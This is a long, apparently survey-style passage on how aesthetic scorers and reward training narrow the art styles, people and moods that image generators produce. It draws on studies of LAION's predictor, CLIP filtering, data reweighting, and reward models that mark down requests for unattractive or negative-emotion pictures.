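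Ferbach and colleagues proved that average ratings still end up higher than in the real data. They also proved that the model can move only a limited distance from the real images if user-picked pictures make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, where $K$ is the number of pictures users choose from. If users choose from four pictures, the share must be below a quarter. Larger shares may be safe too, but the proof doesn't cover them.

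Real images act much like the penalty in pair-based training that keeps the model close to its frozen copy. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) draws this parallel and shows that the process can remain stable when users disagree. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited number of real images did not protect a model from people who deliberately picked pictures to mislead it.

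In Wei and colleagues' experiments, when 90% of the images were real, the ten classes stayed nearly equal for 20 rounds, whichever class the users liked at first. With 50%, four of the less favoured classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) fell from 10% each to between 5.9% and 7.7%. They then used only 33% real images but drew more of them from those four classes. All four stayed above 8%, so choosing which real images to include partly made up for having fewer of them.

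## Which people, cultures and art styles does a rating filter remove?

A small difference in average rating between two styles can lead to a large difference in how many pictures of each a strict filter keeps. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of pictures in two styles. A scorer rates the first style 5.9 on average and the second 5.0, and the scores within each style follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6.

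| Minimum score | First style: pictures that pass | Second style: pictures that pass | Mix after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% and 50% |
| 5 | 93% | 50% | 65% and 35% |
| 6 | 43% | 5% | 90% and 10% |
| 6.5 | 16% | 0.6% | 96% and 4% |

At any score $s$, pictures in the first style outnumber those in the second by a factor of

$$e^{0.9\,(s-5.45)/0.6^2} = e^{2.5\,(s-5.45)}$$

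where 0.9 is the gap between the averages and 5.45 is the midpoint between them. Each extra point on the scale multiplies this factor by about 12, so the imbalance grows quickly towards the top.

The two averages are realistic. When Taylor and colleagues ran LAION's aesthetic predictor on a collection of paintings, the median score was 5.87 for realist works and 4.96 for abstract expressionist ones. The spread of 0.6 is an assumption and is probably too large, since their counts for realist paintings fit a spread of about 0.4. At 0.4, the second style would supply only about one in 750 of the pictures that score 6.5 or more.

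### Museum objects and modern art

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, whose collection spans 5,000 years. They concentrated on a threshold of 6.5 because researchers often use images above it to fine-tune models. Only 177 of the museum's images reached it. The table shows ten of the 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6 or more | Images at 6.5 or more |
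|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
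| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

So few images reached 6.5 that a zero for a small department could be partly chance. The counts at 6 or more are stronger evidence. Across the whole museum, 1.3% of images scored that high. At that rate, the Egyptian and Islamic departments would each have had over 170 such images, and the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania about 80.

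The 177 top images include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect western taste, and they note that western artists have long been fascinated by Japanese art.

Western taste can't be the whole explanation, because Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score of any department. European sculpture and decorative art also did badly, with only one of its 37,709 images reaching 6.5. The predictor seems to score flat pictures of recognisable scenes higher than photographs of vases, statues and jewellery, as the researchers also suggest. To separate the effect of culture from that of object type, someone would have to compare works such as Persian and European paintings of similar subjects. Whatever the cause, a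 filter set at 6.5 would remove all but one of the museum's 67,720 images from these two departments.

The second collection, WikiArt, varies less in culture, since its 81,444 works are mostly by western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Landscapes, cityscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes. Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107 did.

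Taylor and colleagues think "photorealism" describes what the predictor measures more accurately than "aesthetics". That fits the scores of the abstract paintings but not all the others. Impressionist works, with their visible brushstrokes, had a median score of 5.89, slightly above the realist ones. Dalí painted in sharp detail, yet his median was only 5.17. The predictor may respond more to ordinary, recognisable subjects than to how closely a picture resembles a photograph.

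### People named in the captions

Taylor and colleagues also examined the web images that LAION had released after running the predictor. They started with the roughly 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 and asked which words were unusually common in the captions of those that scored at least 6.5. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{score} \ge 6.5)}{P(w)}$$

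Here $P(w)$ is the share of all captions that contain the word $w$, and the numerator is the same share among the captions of high-scoring images. If a word occurs in 2% of all captions and 4% of the high-scoring ones, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. A PMI of zero means the word is equally common in both, and a negative PMI means the filter removes images with that word in their captions more often than average.

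"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of the identity terms. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative values, so a threshold of 6.5 removes images with these words in their captions more often than average. Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to score highly, and those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely to. Terms for Asian and African people had higher PMI values than terms for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

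The last result doesn't show that the predictor scores pictures of Asian or African people higher than pictures of white people. Caption writers seldom mention that someone is white, so most pictures of white people don't count towards any of these terms. The words "white" and "black" are also ambiguous. "White" appeared in the captions of 9,617 high-scoring images, but researchers who checked samples from another web collection found that both words mostly described clothes.

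Some counts are tiny. Among the high-scoring images, 15,706 captions mentioned women, but only 102 contained "gay", 20 "lesbian", nine "transgender", two "bisexual" and none "non-binary". The terms for Latino people had the same PMI as "white", −0.95, so they were roughly 40% to 50% as common as chance would predict, depending on the base of the logarithm. But the estimate for the Latino terms rests on only 26 captions, so random variation alone could easily shift it by a fifth.

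The gap between women and men may also come from the kinds of pictures whose captions mention them. A caption containing "woman" might describe a portrait, which tends to score well, and one containing "men" might describe a product photograph of men's shoes. Taylor and colleagues see the result as an example of the male gaze, the western tradition of depicting women to please male viewers. The WikiArt scores offer only limited support for this, because 0.2% of nude paintings scored 6.5 or more, compared with 4.9% of portraits.

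Being kept by the filter can be a disadvantage. The 25 most common websites supply about 36% of the images rated above 4.5 and 52% of those rated above 6.5. Many of the sites that enter the top 25 at the higher threshold, such as DeviantArt and SmugMug, are where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work. The filter therefore concentrates training on work by people who may lose income to the resulting model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that adding more pictures of women to training sets could make it easier to generate sexual images of them without their consent.

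### Changing skin tone within one photograph

Captions and museum records can show which pictures score well, but they can't isolate the effect of one feature. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested skin tone by making three darker and three lighter versions of each of 210 photographs of real faces, changing only the lightness of the skin.

LAION's predictor usually scored the original photograph highest and gave lower scores to both darker and lighter versions. It had a slight but statistically detectable bias toward lighter skin. On AI-generated faces, the same test had found a bias toward darker skin 6.5 times as strong. Xu attributes most of that earlier result to other differences that appear when an image generator draws people with different skin tones. Audits that use only AI-generated faces can therefore get even the direction of a bias wrong.

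The predictor seems to give lower scores to altered images in general, not just to those with altered skin. When Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, the score fell by about the same amount. Blurring the picture lowered the score about six times as much.

This makes it unlikely that a filter based on LAION's predictor removes many people because of skin lightness alone. The filter may still treat groups differently, because their pictures also differ in hair, clothing, setting and lighting. The captions in LAION's collection and the museum scores reflect all of these at once.

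### Losses before the rating filter

A web image usually has to pass other filters before it gets an aesthetic score. LAION, for example, first used a CLIP model to discard images that didn't match their captions well enough. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public collection for research on training data. The filter kept the 30% of pairs that matched best.

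A face-recognition program found about 11,000 images with a single face in a sample of 100,000. According to the program's labels, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more after. Older women and younger men were the least likely to remain. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that already had fewer pictures.

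English captions also passed far more often than captions in other languages, at a rate of 48%. This is unsurprising because the CLIP model learned from English text. Images from non-western websites generally passed less often than those from western ones, and captions with LGBTQ+ terms passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, so the filter favours the kind of picture sold for advertising.

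Results based on captions can contradict results based on faces. Pictures whose captions mentioned women passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate, but pictures of women's faces passed less often than pictures of men's. Most pictures of women don't have the word "woman" in their captions. The same could be true of LAION's high-scoring images, so a high PMI for "woman" doesn't prove that the aesthetic filter kept more pictures of women.

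Hong and colleagues don't claim that the CLIP model rejects pictures because of who is in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions. Hong and colleagues also relied on programs that make mistakes about people's gender, age and race. But the same pictures are missing from the training set whether the cause is prejudice in the CLIP model or bad captions.

### From the training set to the output

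Neither audit involved training an image model, so they can't show whether the gaps appear in the images a model generates. The most direct evidence comes from a filter for unsafe content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from its image generator's training data. To test the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

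For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered images drew mostly men, and the model trained on filtered images drew almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggested that web images may show women in sexual contexts more often and that the filter itself may have been biased. The filter removed only about 5% of all the images, most of them harmless. Even a filter that removes few images can therefore visibly change who appears in a model's pictures if it wrongly removes more images of one group than of another.

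OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights. For example, if a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

To do this without listing every subject by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell images from the unfiltered collection apart from images in the filtered one. Each image $x$ then received the weight

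$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

This works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule and give every remaining image the same weight, whether it showed a cat or a dog, because all of them had passed. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories, such as dogs, and learn that the filter had left fewer images of them.

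The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1% each. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights, and its pictures for the biased examples became much more like the unfiltered model's.

That was a small imbalance to correct, since the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" relative to "man" by less than 10%. In the example with two styles, with a threshold of 6.5, each surviving picture in the second style would need about 26 times the weight of one in the first. Those survivors would also be untypical of their style, because they are the ones the scorer rated highest. If the filter has removed all the abstract paintings, reweighting cannot restore them.

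According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made its filters for the next version less selective, which gave it more training images and reduced the model's bias against drawing women.

### One model trained on seven mixtures

A controlled experiment gives a clearer idea of how the share of one kind of picture affects the output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on seven mixtures of safe and unsafe images. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe pictures, and used a program to judge the results.

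| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe pictures in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

(The team reached the higher shares at full size by repeating unsafe images.)

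The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when they made up 1.2% of the collection, and 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. If art styles behave the same way, a very large collection doesn't fully make up for a fall in a style's share. The number of images still matters when a subject is so rare that the model hardly has a chance to learn it. The experiment didn't test subjects that rare, since even the smallest mixture had 1,200 unsafe images.

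The effect was strongest at low shares. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 5% reduced unsafe output by about one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero reduced unsafe output by four points. If the same holds for art styles, removing the last few examples of a style would do more harm than halving the number of examples of a common one.

After every unsafe image was removed from the training data, 16.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of this to the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers and had learned from its own web data. An encoder trained to avoid unsafe content reduced the figure to 9.6%. Filtering images may also fail to remove a style completely, because a model can combine what it learned from other pictures. But the training images most affected nudity and sexual content, which depend on knowing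 how something looks. Hateful content, which depends more on context, showed no clear trend. A painting style also depends mainly on how something looks, so a filter may largely remove it.

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the mixture. In OpenAI's result, by contrast, an ordinary prompt exposed the bias, possibly because a picture of a chief executive has to show somebody, so the model must draw a man or a woman even when the prompt doesn't say which. Few ordinary prompts force a similar choice about nudity. An imbalance in the training images should therefore appear in a model's default output mainly when the model has to choose a detail the prompt leaves out, such as gender, age, skin tone or artistic style.

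Later training can undo some of a filter's effect. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, Yandex's small set of excellent images. None of those images were unsafe, yet the share of unsafe output rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. For the model originally trained without unsafe images, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the models became better at drawing realistic pictures of all kinds, including unsafe ones.

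### Who appears when a prompt asks for beauty

Finished models tend to draw a narrow range of people. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, an open model whose makers say they used only safe images. The prompts described men, women and non-binary people with features, such as a straight or hooked nose, that a language model had labelled positive, negative or neutral. Sixty social media users in Britain rated 1,200 of the pictures.

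Raters judged the person to have one of the three lightest skin types on a six-type scale in 86.5% of the ratings, and to look between 18 and 34 in 74%. They placed 22% of the pictures in the more sexualised half of the sexualisation scale, although the prompts didn't ask for sexualised pictures. Prompts with negative features tended to produce more sexualised pictures than neutral prompts for women did.

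Dinkar and colleagues had expected the models to leave out features that people call ugly, but the results were mixed. Pictures of women with negative features matched their prompts better than those of any other group, while pictures of men with negative features matched less well. In some examples, men who were supposed to have deep wrinkles had none.

The study is useful evidence about what these models draw, but it can't identify the cause of the bias because it includes no model trained on the same images without a filter. The bias could come from the web, captions, filtering, fine-tuning or a combination. The prompts may also have contributed, because some included features, such as blue eyes, that are more common in people with light skin.

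### Quotas and separate thresholds

The simplest way to protect a style from a strict filter is to set a separate threshold for it. In the example with two styles, a single threshold of about 6.4 keeps 10% of the collection, but the second style makes up only 4% of the images kept. Separate thresholds of about 6.7 for the first style and 5.8 for the second keep the top 10% of each, so the total kept is the same and the two styles stay equally common.

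Using a separate threshold for each style removes the scorer's bias towards some styles over others, but not its bias within a style. If LAION's predictor gives higher scores to recognisable scenes, the cubist paintings it ranks highest will probably be the least cubist. Meta's approach with Emu was better in principle because people compared photographs of food with other photographs of food by eye.

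Quotas for each subject, such as those WeChat's team set, go further. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes a softer version that Baidu uses. A program sorts the images into 10,000 narrow categories. The chance of drawing from a category depends on its size and its average aesthetic score, and within a category the program draws higher-scoring images more often. This keeps common subjects from crowding out everything else, and low-scoring images may still be used. But a style whose images score low still gets less training than a higher-scoring style of the same size. A builder could avoid this by using the scores only within categories.

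Quotas also depend on the choice of categories. The Met puts Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania in a single department, a grouping that Taylor and colleagues trace to the colonial idea of "primitive art". A quota for that department could be full without any pictures from West Africa. Narrower categories reduce the problem for objects and styles, but they work less well for people, because captions seldom state a person's identity and programs that guess it from faces make mistakes that vary between groups.

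### Several scorers

Using several scorers helps only if they have different biases. Suppose a second scorer rates the two styles equally, and its scores within each style vary independently of the first scorer's. If a builder averages the two scores and keeps as many pictures as a threshold of 6.5 did, the second style's share of the kept pictures rises from 4% to about 11%. But if the second scorer also rates the second style 0.9 points lower, that share falls from 4% to 0.6%, because averaging reduces the random differences in scores but not the bias both scorers share.

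The scorers that Baidu's team tested seemed to have different biases about types of picture. LAION's predictor overrated AI-generated images, for example, while others overrated black-and-white photographs. But scorers can share biases about people. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of matched pictures that differed mainly in a person's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward, two widely used reward models, generally ranked pictures of white people highest, and CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last, so averaging these scores would keep the bias.

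Xu's experiment is a reason to repeat Abdel Magid and colleagues' comparison using photographs instead of artificial pictures. But Xu's results don't contradict theirs, because changing the lightness of someone's skin doesn't change every feature that people associate with race.

Another option is to keep a picture if any one of several scorers rates it highly. A scorer trained on the choices of people who like abstract art could then keep abstract paintings that LAION's predictor would discard. With averaging, a low score from one scorer can remove a picture that another rates highly, which can't happen here. However, this method also keeps every picture that any scorer overrates.

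Taylor and colleagues recommend giving up the search for a better universal score and instead using measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is or which visual tradition it belongs to, without treating any value as better than another. AVA, the main source of ratings for LAION's predictor, already has labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. With such labels, a builder who wants mostly realistic photographs can still select them, and users can see that this was a choice of style.

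## Do models steered toward high ratings make a narrower range of pictures?

Models trained to score highly with a reward model often make a narrower range of pictures, and some become worse at making dark, plain or ugly pictures even when the prompt asks for them. But some models make attractive pictures by default and still follow such prompts well. Researchers have rarely measured variety in models that were only trained on top-rated images.

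### Measuring default variety and range on request

A model may draw nothing but wooden tables when the prompt says "a table", yet draw a glass one when asked. Its default variety is then low, but its range on request is good. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured both for 30 kinds of everyday object and 494 attributes, such as colours, materials and breeds. Their 930 open prompts leave the attribute out ("The dog plays in the grass"), and another 14,641 prompts name one ("The brown dog plays in the grass"). A vision-language model estimates how likely it is that each picture shows each attribute. The score for an attribute $a$ is

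$$S(a) = \bar{s}(a) - \bar{s}(\text{others})$$

where $\bar{s}(a)$ is the average probability for $a$ over all pictures made from a prompt, and $\bar{s}(\text{others})$ is the average for the other attributes of the same type. Suppose the pictures for "a table" average 0.8 for wood and 0.2 each for glass and metal. Wood then scores +0.6, and glass and metal score −0.3 each.

Default variety is 1 minus the average absolute value of these scores, so the tables get 0.6 and a perfectly balanced set would get 1. Range on request is the average score for whichever attribute the prompt named.

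| Model | Parameters | Default variety | Range on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Meta's internal model | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The larger models produced less varied pictures by default but a better range when the prompt asked for it. Aesthetic selection can't fully explain the lower variety, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the most varied pictures by default even though its developers had fine-tuned it on attractive images.

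Guidance strength affected default variety slightly more than the choice of model did. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 in Meta's model lowered default variety from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised range on request from 0.261 to 0.315. Comparing two models' variety therefore means little unless both use similar guidance strengths.

A model can also produce a feature unprompted but fail to produce it on request. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but often failed to when the prompt asked for closed wings. The test doesn't cover people, art styles or moods.

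A simpler measure of variety is the average difference between pairs of pictures. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses it to check for "diversity collapse" in models trained to score higher on LAION's aesthetic predictor or a reward model. This measure can show that a model keeps making similar pictures, but not which subjects or styles are missing.

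### What reward training did to FLUX

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse*, Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several reinforcement learning methods and tested whether its pictures became less varied, an effect they call "preference mode collapse". The reward came from HPSv2.1, a CLIP-based predecessor of HPSv3.

Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four features:

- **Identity.** The prompts describe people of different ages, ethnicities and genders with features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition program measures how similar the resulting faces are to one another.
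- **Style.** The prompts name 27 art styles. A program finds the real painting closest to each picture and estimates how much of a large collection of paintings the model's pictures would match.
- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five copies of an object. The score is higher when the objects' positions overlap less between pictures made from the same prompt.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different levels of saturation, contrast and brightness. The score adds up the standard deviations of all three.

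Most of the four scores measure how much a model varies its pictures when the prompts ask for variety. The layout score comes closer to measuring how much it varies them by default, because the prompt gives the number of objects but not their positions. None of the scores measures whether a picture matches its own prompt, so a model that chose art styles at random could do well on style.

| Model | Training steps | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
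|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (the team's method) | 20 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the team's correction | 300 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO reduced the variety of pictures on all four measures. Flow-GRPO's style score fell by three quarters and its tone score by more than half. Both methods raised the score from HPSv2.1, which supplied the training reward, from 0.310 to about 0.36. But their pictures scored lower than the original model's on a separate aesthetic predictor, and the GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.52.

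People also noticed the difference. Twenty evaluators compared five models on 80 sets of pictures and chose the model that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

SRPO used the same reward model and improved on FLUX's variety scores for faces, style and layout, although its tone score fell. Reward training therefore doesn't always reduce variety. But SRPO ran for only 20 steps, which may have been too few to reduce it.

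### Correcting a taste for gloss

Chen and colleagues blame the reward model's biases. HPSv2.1 tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy pictures, even when that style doesn't match the prompt. In one example, an oily, overworked picture scored well on a prompt for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such a picture, which suggested a way to correct the reward.

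HPSv2.1 turns the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Instead of choosing words by hand, the team learns a list of numbers $b$ that shifts the prompt's list $e$ both ways:

$$e_+ = \frac{e+b}{\|e+b\|}, \qquad e_- = \frac{e-b}{\|e-b\|}, \qquad \tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

With $\omega = 1.5$, the corrected prompt $\tilde{e}$ lies beyond $e_+$ on the line from $e_-$. In the first stage, the team freezes FLUX and adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps to make FLUX's pictures score as highly as possible against $\tilde{e}$. In the second stage, the team freezes $b$ and trains FLUX on the corrected reward.

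The correction may work partly by keeping the model close to the original FLUX. Since $b$ is fitted to pictures from that original model, the corrected reward probably favours pictures with a similar general look. Making a picture glossier than FLUX's usual output would then raise its reward less.

D²-Align had the best scores in all four columns among the methods in the main comparison, but it trained the image model for only 20 steps, against 300 for the two methods that collapsed. The last row of the table is a fairer test, because it shows DanceGRPO with the correction added and its other settings unchanged. The style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205, above the original FLUX's score, and the GenEval score recovered to 0.64. The HPSv2.1 score rose much less than it had without the correction, to 0.319, so some of the recovered variety may come from a weaker push towards high rewards.

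In a separate study of general quality, 20 people chose among five models' pictures for 100 ordinary prompts. They preferred D²-Align's picture 48.2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the models were equally good. D²-Align's pictures were also more varied, so better pictures didn't require the loss of variety seen with the other methods.

### Asking for an unattractive picture

Artists sometimes want blur, clashing colours or bad lighting. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, tested whether image generators can still provide them. (The current version is an ICML 2026 position paper called *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*.)

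The team took 300 captions of everyday scenes and used a language model to rewrite each one so that it described a picture with two to four qualities that people usually dislike. Each image generator made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. The team then used a vision-language model to pick which of the two better matched the rewritten caption. The generator succeeded if the model picked the one made from the rewritten caption, even if it matched only slightly better.

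Eighteen people rated a sample of 40 images between them to check the judge. The judge agreed with them 92% of the time when ties were left out, and 85% when ties counted as failures, as in the main test. The sample left out pictures that might upset people, so the check covers the darkest material less well.

The table also gives HPSv3 scores as a rough measure of conventional attractiveness. Both pictures are scored against the original caption. The first of the two score columns was calculated from the differences the paper reports.

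| Model | Success rate | HPSv3, ordinary picture | HPSv3, picture meant to be unattractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

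DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev after DanceGRPO training. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. Its pictures that were meant to be unattractive even scored higher on HPSv3 than FLUX.1-dev's ordinary ones. The training reward included a CLIP score to keep pictures faithful to the prompt, but this evidently wasn't enough.

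Playground 2.5, which the paper treats as a version of SDXL tuned for looks, also had a clearly lower success rate than SDXL. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore lowered the rate by only two points, which could easily be chance. But the tuned model's unattractive pictures scored 4.1 points higher on HPSv3 than the original's, a difference far too large to be chance. The tuned model still moved in the requested direction, but not as far. The success rate doesn't reflect this because it counts even a slight advantage as a success.

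Guo and colleagues also gave DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea a deliberately unattractive picture that Nano Banana had made successfully, and had both models rework it using the original caption. Both made it more conventional, but DanceFlux raised the HPSv3 score more, by 3.1 points compared with 2.2 for Krea.

Models that seldom draw such pictures may still be able to. Methods that strengthen negative prompts could force FLUX models to produce them, sometimes more successfully than Nano Banana did. These methods needed careful tuning, so they are a poor substitute for a model that follows the request without them.

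### Reward models that mark down what the user asked for

Part of the trouble starts in the reward models. Guo and colleagues gave several of them the rewritten caption and both pictures, and checked whether the picture that the judge had chosen got the higher score:

| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

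CLIP did well despite having learned only to match images with captions, so the captions weren't too complicated for a small model to interpret. HPSv3 did worse than chance. The picture meant to be unattractive was apparently the right answer in most pairs, which inflates the results of any scorer that happens to rate such pictures highly. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, where guessing scores 0.5, CLIP still scores 0.81 and HPSv3 scores 0.39.

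HPSv3's training may explain its low score. It learned from pairs of pictures on which people largely agreed, and probably few of the prompts asked for a bad picture. The better-looking picture could therefore also be the right answer in nearly every pair. However, DanceFlux's reward came from HPSv2.1 and CLIP, not HPSv3.

Reward models also give famous paintings low scores. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, an early Fauvist work, scored 1.73 on HPSv3 with a caption that named the style, while conventionally attractive pictures score around 15. About 10,000 real artworks scored lower on average than AI-generated images, and some reward models ranked them below pictures from very early generators. The researchers acknowledge that a scorer built for AI images may handle paintings poorly, but a generator trained on its scores would still learn to avoid those styles.

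### Angry, frightened and sad faces

Blur and clutter are technical faults as well as artistic choices, so it is understandable that scorers rate them lower. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test on emotion. They generated pictures of happy people and edited only the expression to make angry, frightened and sad versions. They gave each scorer a prompt describing a negative emotion, along with the happy picture and the edited picture that matched the prompt.

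| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

BLIP, like CLIP, only matches images with text. When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the happy one higher in about four out of five cases.

Image generators can have the same bias. FLUX.1-dev scored about 0.5 for all four emotions on a BLIP-based measure of how well faces showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness. Reward training improved the one emotion that the scorers favour and weakened the other three. The prompts were otherwise neutral and mentioned the emotion only once, so a more emphatic request might have worked better.

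The paper also calls the effect on anti-war and other critical art a form of ideological "censorship", though probably an unintended one. In its example, DanceFlux answered a prompt about the horror of war with a clean, almost cheerful picture. HPSv3 scored that picture above the pictures from four other models. This claim relies on example pictures because the researchers think nobody can measure social criticism objectively.

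### Can a model have attractive defaults and still obey?

Many people who type a short prompt want a good-looking picture, and a model that produced random blur would serve them badly. Guo and colleagues accept that an average human preference exists in a statistical sense, but they object to letting it override an explicit request. They compare a model that does this to a fruit sorter that throws out sour pineapples after a customer has ordered one. They argue that the average describes an imaginary person, and that a standard that suits most users still can't replace what a particular user has asked for.

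That answer is convincing for explicit requests, and the paper's own numbers support it. FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.1 Krea and Nano Banana make ordinary pictures with almost the same HPSv3 score, about 12, but their success rates with requests for unattractive pictures are 56%, 78% and 99%. A model can therefore make attractive pictures by default and still make unattractive ones when asked.

Why these models do well is less clear. The researchers suggest that FLUX.1 Krea did well because its developers tuned a raw version of FLUX only lightly, or because tuning to one team's taste did less harm than tuning to an average taste. Google hasn't published enough detail about Nano Banana's training to allow a comparison. The argument also doesn't settle what a model should draw when the prompt gives no instruction, which is when default variety matters.

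### How far this applies to selected training images

Neither of these two studies filtered a training set, and most of their tuned models learned from a reward model's scores. Under the weighting formula, filtering and reward training both shift a model towards highly rated pictures. Reward training can keep pushing the model towards whatever scores highest, including a glossy look that few people want. Filtering probably does less damage, because a model trained on a selected set only learns to imitate that set.

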